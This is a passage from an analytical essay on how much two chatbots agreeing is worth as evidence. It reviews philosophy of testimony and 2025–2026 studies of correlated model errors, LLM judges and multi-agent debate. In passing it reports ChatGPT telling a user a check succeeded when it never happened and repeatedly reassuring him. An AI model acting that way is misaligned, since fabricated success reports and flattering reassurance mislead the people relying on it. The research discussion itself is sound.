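A chatbot that sometimes disagrees looks independent, even when it isn't. In an example from Barnett, Chad rolls a die before each question in a logic exam and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with her, and he is right more often than not if she is, but anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six. Chatbots' answers also vary by chance, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. B's occasional rejections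 make its approvals informative only if B rejects wrong theories more often than right ones.

Goldman allows that an expert who has already heard a colleague's opinion can still add evidence. The expert can take a separate route, such as running a different experiment, or can start from the colleague's reasons, think of objections the colleague never considered, answer them and then agree. In both cases the expert might have caught an error. So if B looked up the distances between forty other market towns and found the same spacing, its agreement would count for a good deal, even though it had read A's praise first. It would count for less if B only wrote another paragraph about general principles of settlement. Nadia may find it hard to tell whether B made such a check, because a chatbot can report a success that never happened, as ChatGPT did to Brooks.

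Even a partial check makes agreement some evidence that an answer is right. In another version of the exam, Chad copies Beth but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If Beth is right five times out of six and Chad never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 83% to about 91%. The figure would stay at 83% if Chad copied blindly and rise to 96% if he worked fully independently.

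Barnett also considers agreement through persuasion, which is closer to what happens when B reads A's argument. A bystander should ask how likely Chad was to be convinced if Beth's argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that he would have agreed either way, his agreement adds little evidence. A's polished, confident prose could have the same effect on B.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent unless there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share influences even if they have never met, so independence must be established rather than assumed. That seems right for chatbots too, because their makers have all used so much of the same public text.

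### Coady's defence of the follower

David Coady thinks Goldman dismissed the followers too quickly. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and says Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. He develops the view in his 2012 book *What to Believe Now*. Alexandra (2014), in a review with the same title, explains that the reply depends on "meta-expertise", the ability to tell who is an expert. A follower with this ability has chosen a guru for good reasons, so the choice is evidence, even if the follower then believes whatever the guru believes.

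Suppose two gurus disagree about a theory and an outsider thinks each equally likely to be right. A follower who can pick the right guru 70% of the time joins one of them. The outsider should now be 70% confident in that guru's answer, even though the follower has never looked at the theory. Coady's real-world example is climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for their belief in human-caused warming, they are good at judging which colleagues to rely on.

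According to Machuca (2014), in another review titled *What to Believe Now*, Coady's book advises laypeople to side with the larger group of experts even when its members haven't formed their opinions independently. Machuca objects that minorities have often turned out to be right, but this is a weak objection, since a good rule of thumb can fail often. A bigger difficulty is what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using what they know themselves. Agreement among a hundred followers is impressive if each of them assessed the gurus, but if ninety-nine joined because the first one did, the outsider has learned about only one choice. Coady also discusses cascades, and treats them as the valid point Goldman was trying to make.

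A bystander can reconcile the two sides by asking, as Barnett does, whether the agreement could have been predicted. If Chad will copy Beth only after judging her reliable, and nobody else yet knows his judgement, then his copying is new evidence because it reveals that he judged her reliable. If everyone already knows that he approved of her, the copying adds nothing, since his approval would have counted just as much if he had been ill on the day of the exam. So a well-chosen guru deserves more trust, but the follower's later agreement isn't further evidence. This is consistent with both Goldman's arithmetic and Coady's point about choosing.

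Neither helps Nadia much, because B didn't choose A. She gave B one opinion and asked whether it agreed. Coady's argument would apply more strongly if she had given B two conflicting assessments without saying which she preferred, and B had picked one. In a relayed loop, the person makes most of the choices, often for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as how warm an answer is.

Coady defends rumours on similar grounds. People tend not to repeat stories they find implausible, so a rumour that has spread far has been filtered many times. Alexandra answers that a story can seem plausible to its hearers without being well supported, especially in a group that shares false beliefs. Alexandra accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to improve as they spread, but there the hearers have something to lose by being wrong, some of them know the facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable.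 Chatbots are poor substitutes for those colleagues because neither A nor B loses anything by passing on a bad theory, though their extensive general knowledge of medieval towns does count in their favour.

### Circular reporting

Intelligence agencies call this problem circular reporting, in which a piece of information seems to come from several independent sources but comes from only one. A standard example is the Niger uranium affair of 2002, in which forged documents about uranium supposedly sold to Iraq lay behind reports that seemed to support one another. One bad source can affect many reports. The CIA eventually retracted more than 100 that relied on a single informant, code-named Curveball, by issuing a burn notice, an official warning to other agencies to disregard a source.

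An analyst who receives a report from a foreign service may be unable to find out where the service got it, but Nadia can trace what each model read because she carried the text herself. A's congratulations on the "independent" review rest on B's reply, which rests on A's own first answer, so they aren't a separate endorsement, though they may look to her like a third one.

The comparison may make B look worse than it is, because B can bring knowledge that A didn't use, while an agency that merely forwards a report adds no observation of its own. A medical second opinion is a better comparison for Nadia. *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, by Dellsén, describes a doctor who sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and works only from the symptoms and test results, whatever she believes when she takes everything into account. Dellsén argues that agreement among experts who work this way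 is a better guide to truth, other things being equal, and that even a slight degree of such autonomy helps.

Dellsén's experts can still exchange evidence and arguments, but they set aside the bare fact that a colleague believes something. Nadia could do the same by giving B the towns' grid references and leaving out the praise. Asking B to ignore praise already in its context may be less effective. Experiments on models that read each other could test this.

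### Agreement without any copying

Even if Nadia does all this in a fresh conversation, shared training may still lead A and B to the same mistake.

In an example from Barnett, millions of people tell the sex of chickens by the bird's strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. If they all call a passing chicken male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, the same as if only one of them had spoken. Even if each person discovered the method separately, the other opinions add no evidence, because the onlooker could have predicted them from the first. By this standard, it matters that rival companies built A and B only to the extent that this makes their verdicts on a wrong theory harder to predict from each other.

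Real chatbots do misapply methods, so a less extreme case is more useful. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine hearing from two friends that there will be a storm tomorrow. The chance of a storm starts at 50%, and weather forecasts are right 80% of the time. One friend's report raises the chance to 68%. The second friend's agreement raises it to 82% if the two saw separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they saw the same one.

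The second report raises the probability from 68% to 76%, even though there is only one forecast, because either friend could have misreported it. The example assumes that each friend passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time, so a second matching report makes it more likely that the forecast did predict a storm. Similarly, when two chatbots summarise the same article, their agreement is evidence about what the article says.

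But agreement helps only up to a point when the sources are shared. If five friends all saw the same forecast, their agreement raises the chance of a storm to just under 80%, and adding more friends can never raise it above 80%, because that is how reliable the forecast is. Five friends with five separate forecasts would raise it to about 98%. Similarly, if A, B and every other chatbot take their view of medieval settlement from the same few books, asking more of them helps Nadia learn what the books imply, but not whether they are right.

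Dependence can make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two people with complementary skills, who rarely make mistakes in the same area. They agree less often than independent judges of the same quality would, and almost never on a wrong answer, so their agreement is worth more than independent agreement. In the extreme case, it guarantees that the answer is right. This is the strongest version of the argument for consulting a rival company's model. The models don't have to be independent, but one has to be good where the other is weak, and a shared tendency toward grand theories would undermine that.

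### How many sources five chatbots amount to

People who worry about shared errors sometimes put the worry into a single figure, the effective number of sources: how many independent sources would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. For *n* sources it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the error correlation, the degree to which two models are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The formula comes from averaging. If each of *n* estimates has an error variance *v*, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *k* independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number.

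Suppose Nadia asks several chatbots for the typical distance between medieval market towns and averages their answers. With a correlation *r* of 0.6, two chatbots are worth 1.25 independent ones, and five are worth about 1.5. No matter how many she adds, the total stays below 1/*r*, or about 1.67. With a correlation of 0.2, five chatbots are worth about 2.8 independent ones.

This applies to averaging estimates that are equally accurate, with the same correlation between every pair. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts, where it matters which mistakes the models share. The two chatbots in the earlier example each endorse 90% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 on wrong theories and none on right ones, two endorsements raise the probability that a theory is right from 1% to only 4.0%. If the correlation is instead 0.5 on right theories and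 zero on wrong ones, they raise it to 8.8%, slightly more than if the verdicts were fully independent.

Pilditch and colleagues make the related complaint that the same correlation figure can come from shared evidence, a shared background or direct conferring. A fresh conversation rules out only the last of these.

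## How often different models make the same mistake

Two chatbots can make the same mistake even if Nadia starts a fresh conversation with each and gives it only her towns' grid references. Researchers have measured how often models do this when consulted separately, mostly using questions with known answers.

### Counting shared mistakes

The simplest measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. This rate should be compared with a chance baseline, the rate at which they would match if each picked a wrong answer at random. The baseline is 1/3 for a four-option question, which has three wrong options, and 1/9 for a ten-option question. The measure is uninformative for yes-or-no questions because two wrong models always give the same answer.

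A baseline of 1/3 is probably too low for most exams. Examiners write some wrong options to be tempting, so two unrelated test-takers would often choose the same one. Two models can also choose the same wrong answer because they favor the same letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found that a preference for certain letters was the largest pattern in their errors beyond overall skill, though this result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

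Error correlation can be calculated from just a score for each answer, such as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. It is zero if one model's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. It works for yes-or-no questions and, with the size of the error as the score, for numerical estimates. But it rises when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right half the time, independently. Their errors have a correlation of 0.33 although they share no misconception. The figure still matters to Nadia, because she can't tell whether her question is one of the hard ones.

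Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy and also separates different wrong answers:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If each is right on 80% of four-option questions, both will be right on 64% and will pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that favour the same answer count as less similar if one is certain of it and the other barely favours it.

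### Exams with an answer key

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed existing results from two public leaderboards, which included models such as Llama 3.2, from 2024. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Nearly every pair was above the chance rate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so comparing their answers would almost never have exposed those mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

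Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at grading each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

Newer models show a similar pattern on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance baseline. If the 87% is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, the baseline is higher than 1/3, because two models choosing randomly among the three wrong options would average 67%.

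A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, which beat 11 of them and was about ten points above their average. Someone who would otherwise have picked a chatbot at random would usually have done better by polling them all. The vote scored below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.905), but Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. Comparing the vote with the best model assumes that the user knows which one that is. Published rankings might give Nadia a fair guess, but she has no answer key for market towns. Still, fifteen independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions, and the models' vote missed most of that gain.

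Her request for a verdict is closer to a judging task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three 2026 models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs with known answers, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. The three models therefore count as 1.41 independent sources by the formula for the effective number of sources.

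Suppose two such judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have that correlation. Both are then wrong on about 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% for independent judges. The first verdict multiplies the odds that the verdict is correct by 11.5, and a matching second verdict multiplies them by only about 1.6.

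Averages over pairs of models can hide the questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, while a standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, though fewer than one such item in total would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) lists 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems on which four models unanimously gave the wrong answer.

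When every model misses a question, the cause may be a flawed question rather than a shared misconception. All 15 models missed five of the questions on Colombian law. One of the five referred to a document that nobody had given the models, and another was ambiguous.

### Forecasts and judgements

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, collected 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, and a version of Claude Sonnet estimate the probability that each question would resolve as "yes". The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.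 Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent sources. By the same formula, three people would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the baseline correlation for this kind of error is well above zero. All the models' errors are measured against the same outcome, so a surprising event makes them all wrong together. If two people each forecast by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1, on questions of which half resolve as yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.75, almost as high as the models'. The right baseline for better forecasters depends on how predictable the events were. A fair human comparison would also use the same questions, whereas the range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from earlier research.

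The figure of 1.2 is still a reasonable guide to how little averaging helps, since averaging forecasts can't remove the error that comes from unpredictable outcomes. But it is poor evidence of a shared blind spot. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation misses this because it measures only how each model's errors vary around their own average. A shared lean toward yes would make two endorsements of Nadia's theory much easier to get, although forecasting world events is very different from judging a theory of market towns.

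Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found that three models shared a bias in a task that required interpretation. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions and labelled why the pupil had gone wrong, such as a slip in procedure or a conceptual gap. They could also answer that the excerpt gave too little information. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, but each model scored only 0.52 to 0.60 against the final human labels.

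Those labels are imperfect. The two human raters agreed with each other at only 0.59 before they discussed 29 disputed excerpts, which is about as well as the models agreed with the final labels. But the models erred in a consistent direction. Their most common mistake was to choose "conceptual gap", whatever label the humans had settled on. In one excerpt the audio became unclear before the pupil finished, and the humans declined to give a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Voting didn't correct this bias, since the models' majority label agreed with the human labels at 0.57, no better than the best single model. Nadia needs an adviser who can say that five towns are too few to support a rule, and these models tended not to say when the evidence was thin.

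Other error correlations measured in 2026 vary widely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel of 21 judges for product data in online shops, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models on 62 tasks.

| Study | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number of sources |
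|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 from 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 from 30 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 from 3 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 from 9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 from 21 |
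| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 1.8 from 2 |

The correlation of 0.12 in the last row is good news for anyone who pairs Claude with Gemini. These two models also scored highest in their group, while the cluster of weaker models had a mean correlation of 0.90 with one another. But the 0.12 comes from only 62 tasks, so the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36.

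An answer from a second model is usually more useful than another answer from the first. In the study of small models, repeated estimates from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so two of them are equivalent to 1.05 independent estimates. Two estimates from different models are equivalent to 1.26.

### What predicts shared errors

Choosing models from different developers does not reliably reduce shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues measured similar correlations between leading models from different companies (0.42) and among three Gemini models (0.40), and the study of small models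 found no clear family effect either.

Accuracy matters more. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are the same. On the four-option leaderboard, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

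Allowing for question difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did, left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged in Hossain and colleagues' main test. This suggests that the overlap doesn't arise just because accurate models fail only on the hardest questions. In the study of small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors in the answer key, and removing them made little difference to the shared error. Such errors could also produce the trend, since excellent models would all be marked wrong on the faulty questions.

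If models with similar accuracy make similar errors, a weaker model might give a more independent second opinion. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, and the effective number of sources rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But an independent opinion helps only if it is also accurate enough. On the same test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

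Training data is the most obvious possible cause, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to test it directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead looked for traces in how models write. They collected responses from 38 models, including GPT-5.6, to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with software that shortens text by exploiting its patterns. Two responses that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou then scrambled each response and subtracted the similarity that remained between the scrambled versions. This removes the effects of length and choice of characters, leaving those of order and structure.

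On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that wrote more differently by this measure chose the same wrong answers less often, with accuracy and differences in meaning held fixed. The mean correlation was a modest −0.22. Under majority vote, panels of five models picked for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou suspect that models have become alike because their training data overlaps and they are trained on other models' outputs, but didn't test this.

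The chance baseline uses the other models' choices to estimate which wrong answers to each question are tempting. This is better than using 1/3, but it counts agreement on a misconception common to nearly all 38 models as chance. The method is good at finding pairs of models that share more mistakes than usual, but less suited to measuring how much all models have in common.

### Disagreement and different citations

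Models disagree too often on everyday claims to be treated as interchangeable. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) tested five models on 997 claims that people had recently submitted to a fact-checking site. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, with Claude Opus 4.8 standing in where Fable 5 returned no usable verdict. All the models could search the web, and each chose one of five verdicts from "True" to "False". They were unanimous on 37% of the claims and differed by a single step, such as "True" against "Mostly True", on another 40%. On the remaining 23%, at least two models were two or more steps apart, and on 3% one chose "True" while another chose "False".

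Jordanov runs the company behind the site, Lenz, which stands to gain if people stop relying on a single chatbot. Even so, these claims are more like Nadia's question than exam questions are, and the result supports consulting several models, because a unanimous verdict was far from certain. Nadia couldn't have used the models' stated confidence to predict whether they would agree, because they rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers.

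The fact-checking data can't show whether the models' errors were independent, because nobody had established which verdicts were right. Models can disagree often and still make the same mistakes. In the Colombian test, the 15 models disagreed on 67% of the questions, but the ones that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

Some people look for independence in the reasons models give for their verdicts. *Do Four LLMs Think Independently?*, an undated post, describes a trial in which Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Grok each judged six claims and listed three specific pieces of evidence for each verdict. The verdicts were identical, but the lists had little text in common. The author used the average overlap in place of the error correlation in the effective-number formula and got 2.83, so on this view the four models count as one source for the verdicts but nearly three for the reasons.

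The trial doesn't show that the models' errors are independent. It measured overlapping text, so two models that stated the same fact in different words appeared to have different evidence. The average overlap was only 0.19 even for the claim that water boils at 100°C at normal pressure, though the four models could hardly have had separate grounds for believing it. The trial also didn't identify any wrong verdicts, so there are no errors to compare.

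The author also concedes that models may make up citations. When models gave free-text answers on Colombian law, only about half of the legal sources they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong sources or didn't exist. Two chatbots that invent references will seldom invent the same one, so their citations can differ because both are unreliable.

Tieman and Markou's data come closest to a direct test, although they compared whole responses instead of citations. With accuracy held fixed, pairs of models whose responses differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs. Under two stronger methods of comparing meaning, the pairs that differed more shared slightly fewer. These results give little support for inferring that two models are independent because they give different reasons. But a sound source that Nadia has looked up is evidence in its own right, whichever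 chatbot supplied it.

### When agreement does track correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined when agreement is a usable sign that an answer is right. Students on a graduate course had asked GPT-4.1 or one of its two smaller versions, all from 2025, each question 50 separate times. Most of the data therefore show how often a model agrees with itself. Nadia could run the same check by asking A a question in 50 new conversations, rather than repeatedly in one chat as Allan Brooks did.

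In every comparison, the more the 50 answers matched, the more likely the most common one was to be right. The relationship was weak to moderate, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was generally stronger on competition mathematics problems, where answers could be any whole number from 0 to 999 and so rarely matched by chance, than on four-option science questions.

A model's agreement with itself was the weakest sign of a right answer for the full GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the three models. On the science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The middle-sized model contradicted itself more often, so its agreement was a better sign that an answer was right. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models, where Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6 but no more accurate.

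The same study also made a small comparison between models from different companies. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions. The figures were 10 of 14 for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, and 6 of 12 for GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7. The agreement expected by chance, adjusted for how often each model picks each answer letter, was between 27% and 38%, and the excess for Opus 4.7 could be luck. Models from both companies usually repeated these shared wrong answers when asked again, so asking each model several times would usually not have exposed the mistake.

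The mathematics results suggest that Nadia would do better to ask each chatbot how far along the road the next town should be than to ask whether a rule exists. Two chatbots would be less likely to give the same distance by accident than to both approve the rule. Chatbots that rely on the same book could still share a wrong figure, but she could check it by measuring.

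## What agreement is worth after one model has read the other

When Nadia consults two chatbots separately, they can share only the mistakes they already had, but in her loop B also read A's praise before giving its verdict. Researchers have studied this kind of contact mainly through multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. An early paper by Yilun Du and colleagues presented debate as a way to improve language models' factual accuracy and reasoning, and many variants followed.

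### Debating compared with voting

A debate collects several answers and lets the models influence each other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by taking a vote before any model had read another's answer. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when every copy could read every other copy's answers.

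| Questions | One copy alone | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Average of all seven sets | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Voting without debate did best overall, and after five rounds of debate the copies did slightly worse than one copy alone. The most striking result is in arithmetic, where a vote raised the score from 81% to 99%. The copies must have made different mistakes, so the right answer usually won the vote. Voting no longer helped after the copies had read each other's answers.

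Debate beat a plain vote by one to three points on medicine and common sense. With a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, voting averaged 72.4%, while the best of nine kinds of debate averaged 69.9%. A larger Qwen model scored about the same either way on school mathematics, with 94.3% for voting and 94.0% for debate.

### Why reading answers needn't improve them

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues describe each debater as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. A debater's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Each time the debater reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight, and it uses the new weights in the next round.

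Suppose a debater has a weight of 4 on the right answer and 6 on a wrong one, so it is right 40% of the time, as is its partner. If the partner gives the right answer, the weights become 5 and 6, and the debater's chance of being right rises to 45.5%. If the partner gives the wrong answer, the weights become 4 and 7, and the chance falls to 36.4%. The fall is smaller than the rise but more likely, so the two balance out. On average the weight on the right answer grows by 0.4, to 4.4 out of 11, which is still 40%. In the paper's version each debater also counts its own last answer, which gives an average of 4.8 out of 12, again 40%.

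A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair game goes up and down but doesn't grow on average, however long the gambler plays. Choi and colleagues prove that a debater's chance of being right is a martingale if that chance always equals the average among the debaters whose answers the debater reads. Identical copies of a model that all read each other meet this condition. So does a single model that rereads only its own answers, which is roughly what ChatGPT did when Allan Brooks kept asking it for reassurance.

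Two different chatbots usually don't meet the condition, but a similar result holds for their average accuracy. Suppose A has weights of 8 for right and 2 for wrong, and B has 2 for right and 8 for wrong. After they exchange answers, A's expected chance of being right falls from 80% to 74.5% and B's rises from 20% to 25.5%. The two are now more alike, but their average chance of being right is still 50%.

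Agreement between two models is less informative after one has read the other. Suppose two independent models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. They agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose they confer until they agree on 90% of the questions, with each still right on 80%. Both are then right on 75% and both wrong on 15%, so when they agree they are right only 83% of the time. Nadia would see the models agree more often, but she could infer less from each agreement. The conditional likelihood ratio measures the same loss for a single endorsement.

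The theorem assumes that debaters count answers without examining the reasons for them. It also assumes that they choose from a fixed list, so a claim about one road can't become a claim about medieval Europe. The theorem can explain how two models come to agree without becoming more accurate, but it can't explain amplification.

### When debate does help

The two debaters' average stayed at 50% because their total weights were equal. Suppose A is much more confident, with weights of 80 and 20, while B still has 2 and 8. One answer from B barely moves A, but one answer from A moves B as much as before, so the average rises to about 52%. If the more confident debater is usually wrong, the average falls to about 48%. Debate therefore helps if the more confident models are also more often right.

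In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this, in which each answer is weighted by its stated confidence. Because language models tend to overstate their confidence, they first trained their models to rate it accurately from 0 to 10 and to use one another's ratings. With this training and more varied starting answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 90.8% for a plain vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On a set of very hard science questions, it scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a plain vote.

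The chatbots in Jordanov and colleagues' fact-checking trial were usually very confident even though they often disagreed, so Nadia can't assume that A's confidence is good evidence that A is right. B would also have little reason to give more weight to A's most confident statements.

Zhu and colleagues had the model produce ten answers and began the debate with the five that differed most. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. The debaters' beliefs still follow a martingale, meaning that further debate is not expected to move them toward or away from the right answer, so the benefit comes entirely from the better start. The proof that varied answers help assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often as others, which is most of what it is supposed to prove. The measured correlation between variety and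 gain from debate was very weak (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the martingale result with a more optimistic theory by Hu and colleagues. In that theory, debate improves accuracy if at least one debater starts with an answer that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. The theory also assumes that other debaters' answers influence a model only by changing its view of what the question is about. That assumption fails when a model agrees because the praise was well written.

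A model can also examine the argument instead of just counting it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a private critique to the theory, in which each debater, after reading the others, puts extra weight on the answer its own examination supports. Suppose the critique adds a weight of 1 for the earlier debater with weights of 4 and 6. If the critique favours the right answer 70% of the time, the expected weight on that answer is 4 + 0.4 + 0.7, or 5.1 out of 12, and the chance of being right rises from 40% to 42.5%. If the critique is so easily swayed that it favours the right answer only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 38.3%.

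In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models mostly needed training to critique each other usefully. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B ordinary training on mathematics problems and tested five copies on four sets of competition-style problems. The copies' vote was correct 54.2% of the time on average before debate and 53.6% after one round. When the researchers also trained the same base model to judge between its own conflicting solutions, the vote rose from 56.7% to 61.6% after one round.

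The gains from critique shrink with each round, while the debaters read increasingly similar text and their answers become more correlated, which reduces the effective number of sources. Liu and colleagues found that on three of the four sets accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined. Mathematics also suits critique because a reader can often spot a wrong step. B would find it harder to examine a general principle of settlement without looking up more towns.

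### Model groups compared with human groups

People who debate also influence each other, so models that do the same may be no worse. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared people and models directly on the Wason card puzzle. Each player sees four cards and picks the ones that could disprove a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, and most people get it wrong at first.

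Shao took 100 recorded human discussions of the puzzle and replayed each one with copies of a DeepSeek model, each starting from one participant's original answer. Among the 45 groups in which every human spoke, 51% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the replays in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, where it works through the problem at length before answering. Limiting the comparison to these groups matters because about a fifth of the people never posted, and a silent member with an unchanged answer prevents full agreement.

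Shao also ran the replay with the other members' messages hidden, which shows how much of the agreement came from reading those messages. The last column is calculated from Shao's figures.

| Mode and condition | Groups in full agreement | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Share of agreements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messages hidden | 31.0% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 85% |
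| Chat, messages visible | 87.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| Reasoning, messages hidden | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning, messages visible | 100.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% | 88% |

In chat mode, twice as many groups agreed on the right answer when the copies read each other's outputs, but almost seven times as many agreed on a wrong one. The discussion helped the groups, but it made their agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was right. In reasoning mode, the copies mostly found the right answer on their own, and reading each other's outputs led a few groups to a wrong one.

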